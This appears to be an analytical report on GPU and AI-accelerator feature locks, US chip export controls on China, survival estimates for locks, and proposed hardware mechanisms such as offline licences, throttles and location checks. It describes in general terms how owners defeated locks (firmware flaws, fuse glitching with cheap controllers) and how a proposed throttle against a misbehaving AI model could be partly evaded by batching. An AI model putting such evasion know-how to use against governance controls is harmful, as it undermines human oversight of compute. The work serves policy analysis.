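Workshops in China have doubled the memory of RTX 4090 cards from 24 to 48 GB. They move the GPU to a new board that has two memory chips on each connection instead of one. The card also needs firmware that recognises the extra chips. This is probably a genuine Nvidia image, because Nvidia's cards check firmware signatures. The conversion lets one card hold a model that would otherwise need two, but it adds no bandwidth. It also leaves the TPP unchanged, and the 2023 thresholds did not cover memory. The same approach would raise an RTX 5090 to 64 GB with ordinary chips, and Nvidia sells the same die with 96 GB in the RTX PRO 6000.

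Cards labelled A100 7936SP appeared on the Chinese market in early 2024. The name implies 7,936 cores, or 124 active SMs instead of the usual 108. The cards' origin is unclear. They may have been engineering samples, and there is no sign that anyone made them with the fuse attack published in 2026.

#### Software for slower links

The Chinese company DeepSeek adapted its software to the H800. Its December 2024 technical report describes training the V3 language model on 2,048 of these chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts, or experts. DeepSeek spread the experts over many servers but sent each token to at most four servers. It also avoided splitting individual layers between chips during training, which would have required constant exchanges over the slowed links.

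DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 SMs, or 15%, to move data while the others calculated. The slower links can't account for all of that, because the network between servers was slower still and an H100 would have used the same network. The software reduced how much the model depended on the slower links but did not restore their speed, much as programs on the CMP 170HX avoided its throttled instruction.

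Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, according to documentation it published in November 2024. Gupta and colleagues examined the training code and found several ways it saved memory and time. The model is also a mixture of experts and uses BF16 numbers. A program called DeepSpeed spreads the parameters and the intermediate results of training over many chips, which exchange data directly over the network. The H20's larger memory also helped, at 96 GB compared with 80 GB on the common version of the H100.

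### Are limits on specifications futile?

*Whack-a-Chip* uses Tencent's model to argue that export limits based on hardware specifications don't work. Gupta and colleagues give three reasons: Chinese companies still obtain restricted chips, better software lets them train competitive models on permitted ones, and Nvidia has a strong financial reason to design another chip just below the limit whenever the government tightens it. Lowering the limit to cover every useful chip would cost US companies a great deal, and smuggling, stockpiling and renting would continue. They also point to China's own chips and to the P2P patch, which could make data centres built from gaming cards more effective.

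They would rather the government identify harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for them and train models on limited hardware to estimate what Chinese companies can do. They also recommend monitoring published code. Tencent's code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, the BF16 number format, which requires an Ampere or newer chip, and network transfers that Nvidia reserves for data centre products. This narrowed down the possible chips but could not distinguish a permitted H20 from a banned H100. They knew Tencent had used H20s only because Tencent said so.

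The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "possible" to "futile". Hunyuan-Large shows that a company can train a strong model on H20s, but not how much more this costs than using faster chips. Matching one H100's peak arithmetic speed takes almost seven H20s, plus the servers, power and networking to run them. American companies can also use most of Tencent's software methods, and can run them on faster chips, so the methods help both sides and don't necessarily close the gap.

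CSIS describes the 2022 rules as designed to degrade China's AI capabilities over time, not to stop its progress at once. On that view, the rules aim to cause delay and extra cost, so a workaround is evidence against them only if it is cheap. IFP takes a similar position, blaming the setbacks on late rules and poor enforcement and arguing that Chinese companies would have advanced much faster with full access. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

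Buyers' behaviour supports this reply, since companies that risk buying smuggled chips must think the permitted ones a poor substitute. But three Chinese companies ordered 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, so the H20 was far from useless. By IFP's comparison, which counts chips, the order was more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI computing cluster. In peak arithmetic speed, 1.3 million H20s equal only about 195,000 H100s, roughly one Colossus.

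The H20 was better at running models than at training them. IFP says it was 20% faster than the H100 at running them. It was faster because its memory delivers 4.0 TB/s, 19% more than the H100's 3.35 TB/s. The rule limited arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could sell a compliant chip that beat the banned H100 at a task that was becoming more important. IFP recommended adding a limit on memory bandwidth.

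*Whack-a-Chip* is therefore right that a limit on one specification encourages chipmakers to design a chip that is strong in another. Its evidence doesn't show that the limits failed to slow Chinese companies down. Testing that would require estimating what those companies would have built with unrestricted chips, and any such estimate would be disputed.

US rules also prohibited the H20's use in supercomputers above a certain size, which IFP put at about 2,700 H20s, but nothing in the chip enforced this limit. To comply, buyers would have had to divide the 1.3 million chips among about 500 separate data centres. IFP thought this unlikely and suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule. Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports violated this restriction.

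### The rules in late 2026

US policy has since moved partly away from cut-down chips. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials now review licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. They still refuse licences for faster chips by default.

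The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's. A chip can qualify only if it was on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a new chip cut down for China would not qualify. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen customers who would use the chips remotely.

An independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before export, including TPP, memory bandwidth and link speed, but it is allowed to test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. A chip whose firmware held it just below an export limit would pass, even if a buyer could remove the firmware restriction after export.

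Few of these chips may now reach China. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast.

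Two days later, a new rule restricted renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows restricted chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

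The rule also requires licences for restricted chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government announced in January 2025 but never enforced.

Enforcement of the rental rule depends on exporters and data centre operators rather than on the chip. They have to identify their customers' parent companies and count how much computing power each receives. Like the data centre clause in the GeForce licence, the rule probably works best against large cloud companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared.

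## How long each kind of lock lasted

The locks in the earlier sections lasted from no time at all to just over eight years. The table sorts them by the time from the first sale of the named product to the first public unlock of any kind. Locks with no known unlock come last. Some unlock dates are approximate, so those times are given as ranges or maximums.

| Lock | Enforcement layer | First sale | First partial unlock | First full unlock | Months | Removal needed |
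|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Alder Lake chips, AVX-512 | Motherboard firmware | Nov 2021 | – | Nov 2021 | 0 | Software |
| RTX 3060, first mining limit | Driver, with signature checks | 25 Feb 2021 | 15 Mar 2021 | Unclear | 0.6 | Software |
| Phenom II X3, fourth core | Setting that firmware could change | Feb 2009 | – | Feb 2009 | Under 1 | Software |
| Radeon HD 6950, shaders | VBIOS | Dec 2010 | – | Dec 2010 | Under 1 | Software |
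| Revised LHR cards | Driver, with signature checks | May 2021 | Aug 2021 | May 2022 | 3 (partial), 12 (full) | Software |
| RTX 3050 and 3080 12 GB, mining limit | Driver, with signature checks | Jan 2022 | Early 2022 | None by Oct 2022 | Under 4 (partial), over 9 (full) | Software |
| Radeon R9 Fury, shaders | Fuses that software could override | July 2015 | – | By Dec 2015 | At most 5 | Software |
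| GTX 690, Quadro functions | Board straps | May 2012 | Mar 2013 | None known | 10 (partial) | Soldering |
| RTX 4090, P2P | Driver | Oct 2022 | – | Apr 2024 | 18 | Software |
| CMP 170HX, arithmetic and 64 GB of memory | Signed firmware and fuses | Sept 2021 | 2023 | June 2026, except INT8 | 16–28 (partial), 57 (full) | Software |
| GTX 1080, vGPU | Driver | May 2016 | Feb 2021 | None confirmed | 57 (partial) | Software |
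| CMP 170HX, last 16 GB and extra SMs | Fuses | Sept 2021 | – | Nov 2026 | 62 | Laboratory technique |
| GeForce cards, encoder cap | Driver | Mar 2012 | – | By spring 2019 | At most 86 | Software |
| RTX 20 series, tensor limit | Setting behind signed firmware | Sept 2018 | – | Oct 2026 | 97 | Software |
| GTX 750 Ti, Quadro identity | Probably fuses | Feb 2014 | None by Oct 2016 | None by Oct 2016 | Over 32 | Unfinished |
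| RTX 3090, vGPU | VBIOS or fuses | Sept 2020 | None by Sept 2025 | None by Sept 2025 | Over 60 | Unfinished |
| Later Alder Lake chips, AVX-512 | Fuses | Mar 2022 | None known | None known | No dated check | Unfinished |
| RTX 50 series, tensor limit | Unknown | Jan 2025 | None by Dec 2026 | None by Dec 2026 | Over 22 | Unfinished |

Owners removed 14 of these 18 locks at least in part, using only software for 12 of them. The fuse attack on the CMP 170HX, the one laboratory technique, takes more skill than money. Popular AI reports that other owners repeated it with a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a hobbyist controller board that costs a few dollars.

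The table omits most of the chips Nvidia cut down for China, because their owners have good reasons to keep an unlock secret. It also omits the signature checks on VBIOS files, which mainly protect other limits. KitGuru's *New Nvidia GPU BIOS flashing tool allows users to bypass signature checks* dates those checks to the GeForce 900 series of 2014, so they had lasted eight or nine years when tools bypassed them on older cards in 2023.

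### Setting the clock

The table counts a lock as lasting until the first public method with some evidence that it worked, so an announcement alone does not count. Counting the fake LHR unlocker of February 2022 would have given the revised limiter nine months instead of twelve. Counting the April 2021 press reports that listed the RTX 3080 as open to vGPU would have given that lock seven months, although it still worked in 2025.

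Other choices are harder to settle, and some of them change the answer a great deal:

| Lock | Months in the main table | Another way to set the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, first mining limit | 0.6 (18 days) | Stop when Nvidia released the driver, not when the press noticed | 11 to 17 days |
| GTX 1080, vGPU | 57 | Start at Johansson's first published attempt | 1 month |
| CMP 170HX, arithmetic and memory | 57 | Start when Ethereum mining ended | 45 months |
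| RTX 20 series, tensor limit | 97 | Start with the RTX 40 series, which had the same limit | 48 months |
| RTX 20 series, tensor limit | 97 | Start at Pry's paper on the firmware flaw | 4 months |

A few weeks' difference in the start date hardly matters for the long-lived locks. TechPowerUp dates the CMP 170HX to 1 September 2021, and Tyson reported a shop listing on 25 October, but the card's limits lasted nearly five years by either date. The length depends more on whether a workaround, such as avoiding the card's throttled instruction, counts as removing the limits. A 2023 review described this method, and Hackaday's *Hacking an NVIDIA CMP 170HX crypto GPU for EM sim work* (2024) brought it to a wider audience that September, three years after the card went on sale.

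How long a lock lasted also depends on what counts as a full unlock. Driver 470.05 worked only on Windows and, as Smith noted, left some mining checks in place, so the table lists it as partial. The software unlock of the CMP 170HX left INT8 calculations restricted, so the first full unlock has no confirmed date for someone who needs them.

A vendor that wants to protect its prices needs a lock to hold while it is selling the product, so it should measure the lock's life from first sale. By that standard, the tensor limit succeeded completely on the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, because Nvidia had already launched their successors when the unlock appeared. Someone who needs a limit to withstand a determined attacker should care more about how long it held after someone first seriously tried to remove it. For vGPU on the GTX 1080, that was about a month, if Johansson had not been working on it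 for long before he published anything.

### Strong locks or weak interest

A lock can last for years because it is hard to break or because few people try. The vGPU lock is the clearest example of the second. It was a driver check on a computer the owner controlled, yet it lasted as long as the signed firmware that locked the CMP 170HX.

Prices suggest that interest in the CMP 170HX was weak as well. TechPowerUp gives its launch price as $4,299, but used cards cost less than $200 just before the unlock became public. If many people had expected an unlock, some would have bought cards to resell after it, and the price would have risen sooner. Few people can have thought it worth spending months trying to unlock a card that sold for so little.

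The tensor limit lasted so long partly because demand for AI hardware came late. Home use of language models grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when cards with the limit had already been on sale for 50 of its 97 months. According to TechSpot, the used RTX 3090 later became the usual choice for running models at home, mostly because of its 24 GB of memory. But the tensor unlock adds no memory and barely speeds up a chatbot's replies, so even these owners had less to gain from it than its name suggests.

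Weak interest is only part of why these locks lasted. The tensor limit lasted 47 months after ChatGPT's release, and the CMP 170HX's limits lasted 43. People were looking for ways around them. In May 2025, Xing listed three theoretical routes to the CMP 170HX's full speed: cracking Nvidia's drivers, building on its open-source driver code, and writing custom programs. Xing warned that the second might fail because the restrictions could be in the GPU System Processor, which runs Nvidia's own firmware. Thirteen months later, Pry published a route Xing had not listed, a flaw in the security processor.

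The RTX 4090's lock on P2P transfers was in driver code that Nvidia had published, and it lasted 18 months. The card went on sale a month before ChatGPT, so nearly all of that time fell within the AI boom. The two locks behind signed firmware lasted roughly two and a half times as long over much the same period. They also differed in what an unlock was worth and how many people owned the cards, so the signed firmware may not account for all of the gap.

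Better evidence comes from features that a vendor moved to a deeper layer while buyers still wanted them:

| Feature | Earlier lock | Later lock |
|---|---|---|
| Quadro identity on a GeForce | Board straps, 10 months | Probably fuses, over 32 months |
| vGPU on a GeForce | Driver, 57 months | Hardware support missing or disabled, over 60 months |
| AVX-512 on Alder Lake | Motherboard firmware, 0 months | Fuses, no unlock known |

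In each pair, the old method stopped working even though people knew what an unlock was worth and had experience from the first one. This is fairly good evidence that a lock's depth affects how long it lasts. The evidence is weakest for vGPU, because Nvidia allowed pass-through in 2021, which may have satisfied some of the people who would otherwise have worked on unlocking newer cards.

The word "fuse" is not enough by itself, as the R9 Fury's five months at most show.

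### Missing cases and unfinished ones

The 18 rows are not all independent tests, because three cover versions of one mining limiter and two concern the same CMP card. A single discovery, Pry's flaw, may also have broken the two longest-lived firmware locks, and the date of that discovery depended partly on luck.

Locks that held are also less well documented, because people write about successful unlocks more often than failed ones. The Maxwell row exists only because one owner published his failed experiment on a GTX 750 Ti. There must be other restrictions that owners tried and failed to remove but never wrote about.

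Counting only broken locks can make the average life look much too short. Suppose every lock has the same chance of being broken each month, and the average life is 60 months. After three years, 45% of the locks will have been broken, and those will have lasted 16 months on average. The true average is almost four times that.

Private unlocks cause the opposite error, making a lock seem to have lasted longer than it did. This may have happened with vGPU, which some people claimed to have unlocked privately before the public unlock. A company that owned thousands of restricted cards would have even less reason to publish its method. The table therefore shows how long each lock lasted before a public unlock, and the first private one may have come much earlier.

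The layer that holds a lock and the incentive to remove it also vary together. Nvidia put its mining limits mainly in the driver, and miners could earn money from the first day by removing them. The tensor limit and the CMP 170HX's limits were in deeper layers, and for years few people would have earned much by attacking them. Nobody has a record of miners attacking a limit set only by fuses, or of hobbyists casually attacking a dozen driver checks. With so few cases, no statistical method can separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the incentive.

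#### Counting a lock that still holds

The RTX 50's tensor limit has lasted at least 22 months, but its final duration is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation "censored". Leaving out censored locks understates how long locks last, as in the example above. Counting this one as 22 months does too, because it assumes the lock will be broken today.

A simple remedy is to include the months observed for locks that are still in place. If owners have removed d locks, and all the locks together were observed for T months, the estimated chance of removal per month is r = d/T. The chance that a lock is removed within the next m months is then 1 − e^(−rm), which reaches 50% at about 0.69/r months.

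If no one is known to have broken a lock, its months should be counted only to the last date someone is known to have checked. For the GTX 750 Ti, that is October 2016, because nobody seems to have recorded a later attempt. For vGPU on the RTX 3090, it is September 2025, when a maintained guide still listed the card as unsupported. The fused Alder Lake chips have no dated check, so they add no months. The strictest mining limiter is different because Nvidia removed it in October 2022, before anyone had fully unlocked it.

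Buyers removed the encoder cap at some point before spring 2019, so it lasted at most 86 months.

The formula assumes that the monthly chance of removal stays the same, which is probably false because demand changes and researchers build on one another's work. The Kaplan–Meier estimate doesn't need this assumption. It recalculates the share of locks still in place each time one is removed. With only two or three removals in a group, however, it would add little information and make the results look more precise than they are.

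### Estimating a new lock's life

The following procedure uses the table for a lock that is new or still holding.

1. Define what would count as removal. Full speed on one operating system may be enough for a hobbyist but not for a company.
2. Find the easiest layer to defeat.
3. Choose the locks in the table that depend on a similar layer, and include the unfinished ones.
4. Calculate the monthly chance twice, once from first sale and once from the date when people began to want the feature.
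5. Adjust for what is different about this lock, such as the value of an unlock, the number of owners and any published flaw in a related product. State the adjustment as a number so that others can dispute it.
6. Give a range of dates, and repeat the calculation when something changes.

A first estimate of how long a lock will last should be short if the owner can reach it through the driver, the motherboard or an unprotected setting. Owners at least partly removed six of the 11 such locks in the table within four months. The slowest removal with a firm date took 57 months. If people can earn money from an unlock, it is safer to assume that a partial one will appear within a few months.

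#### The RTX 50 series' tensor limit

Nvidia still sells RTX 50 cards with the half-speed tensor limit. On 1 December 2026 the *gpu-unlock* project listed the series as unsupported. The estimate below is for a public tool that restores the full rate. It assumes that the circuits can run at that rate, as they could in the three earlier generations.

Five locks in the table have usable dates and are protected, or probably protected, by signed firmware or fuses. They are the CMP 170HX (57 months, counted once), the older tensor limit (97 months), the GTX 750 Ti's identity (32 months), vGPU on the RTX 3090 (60 months) and the RTX 50's own tensor limit (22 months). Owners removed two of the five over a combined 268 months, a rate of about 0.75% per month. Including the VBIOS signature checks would raise the rate only to 0.8%.

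The second calculation uses only the three locks on AI performance and counts months from November 2022 at the earliest. The count is 43 months for the CMP 170HX, 47 for the older tensor limit and 22 for the RTX 50's limit. Two removals in a combined 112 months give a removal rate of 1.8% per month.

Doubling the rate seems reasonable, though the adjustment is a matter of judgement. Interest is much higher now than it was for most of that period, and the developers of the tool for the older cards know which setting they need to change. But they adapted the tool to two other generations in only about a week, and after more than a month they have nothing for the RTX 50, so the same flaw probably doesn't work there without much more effort.

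| Assumption | Chance of removal per month | Chance by December 2027 | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five locks, from first sale | 0.75% | 9% | 93 months |
| AI locks only, from November 2022 | 1.8% | 19% | 39 months |
| AI locks only, rate doubled | 3.6% | 35% | 19 months |

The last row gives a 50% chance of an unlock by about July 2028, three and a half years after the first RTX 50 cards went on sale. The chance of an unlock by about March 2027 is 10%, as is the chance that the limit will last past spring 2032.

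The real uncertainty is wider than that because there were only two removals. The true monthly rate could plausibly be as low as a fifth of the calculated one or as high as three times it, even before the doubling. If both unlocks came from one flaw, it would be fairer to count them as one removal, which would halve every rate in the table. A company with its own security researchers might also find an unlock before the public does, or might already have found one.

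Another quiet year should lower the rate in the second row only slightly, from 1.8% to 1.6%, but a published flaw in the RTX 50's security firmware should prompt an immediate revision of the estimate.

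## Judging a proposed limit on AI accelerators

Researchers have proposed locks for data centre accelerators that would enforce government rules instead of a vendor's prices. These hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that enforce or verify a rule about the chip's use. Some would only report a chip's location or how much work it had done. Others would slow or stop the chip, so the history of GPU locks is some guide to how well those locks would resist removal.

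### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about eight days at the A100's 1.41 GHz.

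When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence with the right device ID, a valid signature and a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records that number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and lets the chip run normally. The meter counts down with every clock cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip stops until it finds another licence. An operator can request licences by email and load them by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection.

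The design requires a chip that verifies its firmware, refuses to go back to an older version (rollback protection) and has memory that the owner cannot rewrite, so that nobody can use a licence twice. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists the first two features. Petrie infers that the H100 also has some secure memory, because it must store its minimum firmware version somewhere. On that basis, Petrie estimates that a chipmaker could build a prototype in three months and a more robust version in six.

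The secure memory may be too small to record every used licence. Petrie suggests counting used licences with spare fuses, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spares. If each licence uses one fuse and the chip has 100, licences must last 18 days on average to cover five years. In this design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, so an operator who restarted every chip weekly would run out of fuses in less than two years. The chip could instead request new permission from the regulator at every start, which needs no record of old licences but makes every restart depend on the regulator's reply.

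### Meters and throttles

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into the licence, a meter and a throttling action. The meter could count clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory or to other chips. The throttle could stop the chip or slow only one function. The paper cites Intel On Demand as a system that companies have already used, although its customers had little reason to attack it.

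A chip can also slow down on command. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose this mainly as a defence against an AI model that misbehaves while running on the chip. They simulated an A100 with four controls on its memory system. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory on the die that all the SMs share, and one acts on the small memory inside each SM. The table shows how much performance fell at each control's strongest setting, which cut a resource to an eighth or made a delay eight times as long.

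| Control | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | −80% | −3% |
| Longer L2 delay | −3% | −80% |
| Lower L2 bandwidth | −66% | −19% |
| Less access to memory inside each SM | −63% | −17% |

Each control would need at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, a negligible addition to a GPU. The chip could change the setting in one clock cycle, and the slowdown would take full effect in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Most other programs in the simulation, such as graphics and scientific code, slowed much less than the language models.

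Ma and Forzani argue that software could not avoid these limits because their test programs already adapt to the available resources. But their results suggest that if a chip had only the L2 delay, its operator could partly avoid the limit by grouping more requests together. The delay matters most when the model handles few tokens at once, and loses its effect as the number grows past roughly 500 to 1,000. Applying several controls at once should prevent this, but a stronger test would give programmers a throttled chip and a reason to speed it up. On the CMP 170HX, for example, avoiding a single throttled instruction made FluidX3D about 3.4 times as fast.

 

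The design also doesn't specify how to decide when to throttle, relying instead on a separate detector or a signed command from some authority. Miners first beat Lite Hash Rate by staying below its detector's threshold, so a better throttle would not have stopped them.

### How ready the proposals are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. These are some of the ratings:

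| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near term | Location checks by software, chip registers |
| Requires research and development | On-chip metering, off-switches, remote disabling, licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that several parties must approve, limits on links built into the chip |

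Everything that resembles a feature lock is in the bottom half of the table. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) advocates offline licensing as part of a worldwide system for pausing AI training, and also acknowledges that some mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready.

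Petrie's estimate of six months and Ansari's of several years differ partly because Petrie describes a minimal version that remains open to physical attack, while Ansari describes hardware that could support a treaty between rival states. Ansari based the ratings on published work, not tests on chips, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

### The requirements and past unlocks

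Offline licensing stops every program, so it does not have to recognise AI work, and Petrie therefore expects it to be simpler to build than the mining limiter. A licence that allowed scientific computing but not AI training would have to tell the two apart. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work.

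Internal builds without the licence check would be a danger from the start, as driver 470.05 was for the mining limiter. Petrie considers a stolen signing key and an employee who plants a backdoor, but Nvidia's actual failure was to release a build by mistake. Rollback protection would block a leaked build only after the chipmaker raised the minimum version and the chip received the update.

Chips already in use have the same problem with today's firmware, which contains no licence check. Somebody must install the new version on each chip and raise the minimum version it accepts. Petrie suggests making this a condition of easy approval for future purchases, with each chip signing a statement that it has updated. That could persuade a cloud company that wants to buy more chips, but not a smuggler who already has them.

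A flaw in signed code, like the one Pry found in June 2026, is harder to contain. Petrie's remedy is a repaired version and a higher minimum version. The regulator could refuse new licences to chips that had not updated, an option Nvidia lacked with gaming cards. But an owner who has used the flaw to turn off the licence check no longer needs licences, so the repair protects only the chips that nobody has unlocked yet.

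Attackers can also make a chip skip a check by disturbing its power supply. Ansari quotes a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, wrote that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The November 2026 attack on the A100 die shows why, in a design that counts licences with fuses, blowing an extra fuse must never loosen a restriction.

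Petrie has also designed off-switches that would make physical attacks more laborious. Thousands of small circuits across the die would each check licences and control a piece of essential logic. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. A physical attacker would have to defeat many of them, but because the circuits share a design, a mistake in it would be present in every one. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against power glitches.

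### How far the GPU record carries over

An unlocked accelerator may be worth far more than an unlocked gaming card, and its owner may be a government with its own chip laboratory. The GPU locks that lasted longest faced few serious attackers for most of that time. A lock on accelerators is therefore likely to be broken sooner than the history of GPU locks suggests, and the public might never hear about it.

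Ansari replies that states cannot cheaply open and edit thousands of chips one by one, and that a backdoor planted during design or manufacture is the greater danger. Ansari expects well-funded groups to use power glitches on selected chips, but not on an industrial scale. Seven months after the paper appeared, hobbyists were repeating a glitch attack with a controller that cost a few dollars. The price of equipment is therefore a poor defence against glitching, although labour and damaged chips may still limit the scale of attacks.

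The case for optimism is that cloud companies still need repairs, software and the next generation of chips from Nvidia after a sale, whereas gamers and miners needed nothing more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in Southeast Asia must reportedly join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners. A company that depends on Nvidia in these ways has a lot to lose if an inspector finds a modified chip.

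For such companies, a limit may only need to expose tampering. Ansari compares this to nuclear inspections, which aim to detect cheating and cannot physically prevent it. If an operator had modified a tenth of its chips, an inspector who checked 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, assuming the inspector could recognise a modified chip. Extra blown fuses are permanent evidence, but the tensor unlock of October 2026 disappears when the card loses power.

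These advantages mostly do not apply to smuggled chips, whose owners have already broken the rules, receive no official service and do not invite inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who fear discovery from those who are indifferent to it. A licence must withstand attacks from the second group, but only until the chip is obsolete, because a chip that stays locked until then is of no use to a smuggler.

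### The value of unlocking a fleet

Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators and firmware limits each one to half speed. At full speed, each chip would do $2 of work an hour, and it will run 6,000 hours a year for three more years. Removing the limit would add $1 an hour per chip, which over the three years comes to $18,000 per chip and $180 million for the fleet. All the inputs are illustrative, and the example ignores electricity.

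Developing an attack costs $5 million. If the attack is software that works on every chip and costs $50 per chip to install, the company gains $174.5 million. It would break even with about 280 chips.

Now suppose the attack takes 15 hours per chip, about what one hobbyist needed for the fuse attack on the CMP 170HX. At $100 an hour, labour costs $15 million. If the attack destroys 5% of the chips, the company gains nothing from unlocking those and also loses the $9 million of work they would have done at half speed. The net gain is still $142 million.

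The same calculation for other restrictions gives these results:

| Restriction | Net gain, software attack | Net gain, work on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | $30.5 million | −$2 million |
| Half speed | $174.5 million | $142 million |
| No work without a licence | $354.5 million | $322 million |

Requiring work on each chip defeats the attack on the mild cap but makes little difference to attacks on the severe caps. A complete stop also removes the owner's main reason for caution, because the owner loses nothing by breaking a chip that already cannot work. Even if the attack destroyed half the unlicensed chips, the owner would gain $160 million.

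Time and secrecy could matter more than the cost of labour. The work on 10,000 chips would take 150,000 hours, or a year for 75 people, any of whom might reveal it. Each year under the half-speed cap costs the company $60 million, almost twice the $32.5 million difference between the two attacks.

The risk of punishment can make an attack unprofitable for a company with a legitimate business. If discovery would cost the company $500 million in lost supplies and customers, the software attack becomes unprofitable once the chance of discovery reaches about 35%. An attack that requires work on each chip becomes unprofitable at 28%, and it is also more likely to be discovered. A smuggler with no legitimate business would not face the same penalty.

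### Nvidia's objections and the bills in Congress

Nvidia opposes remote disabling. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill of that name, quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August 2025 Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single point of failure to exploit.

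The GPU record gives this objection some support. A flaw like Pry's in a licensing system might let an attacker stop other people's chips. Petrie would reduce the danger from the theft of a regulator's key by requiring several regulators to sign each licence. That does not answer the political objection, which Ansari considers the main one: countries that import chips would not want foreign governments to be able to turn the chips off.

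Nvidia has become more willing to track chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports each chip's identity and location. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

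The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists site audits, certificates from US companies and location checks by ping as acceptable methods. In a ping check, a trusted server times the chip's reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay shows the farthest the chip could be from the server. According to a clause quoted by the Action Fund, the bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch".

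The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

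The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. None of the three had become law by then.

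A location check could be vulnerable to some of the same attacks as a licence, although it would not stop a smuggled chip from working. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could load it into another chip in a permitted country, which would respond in place of the first. Disconnecting the chip would not defeat the check, because the missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.
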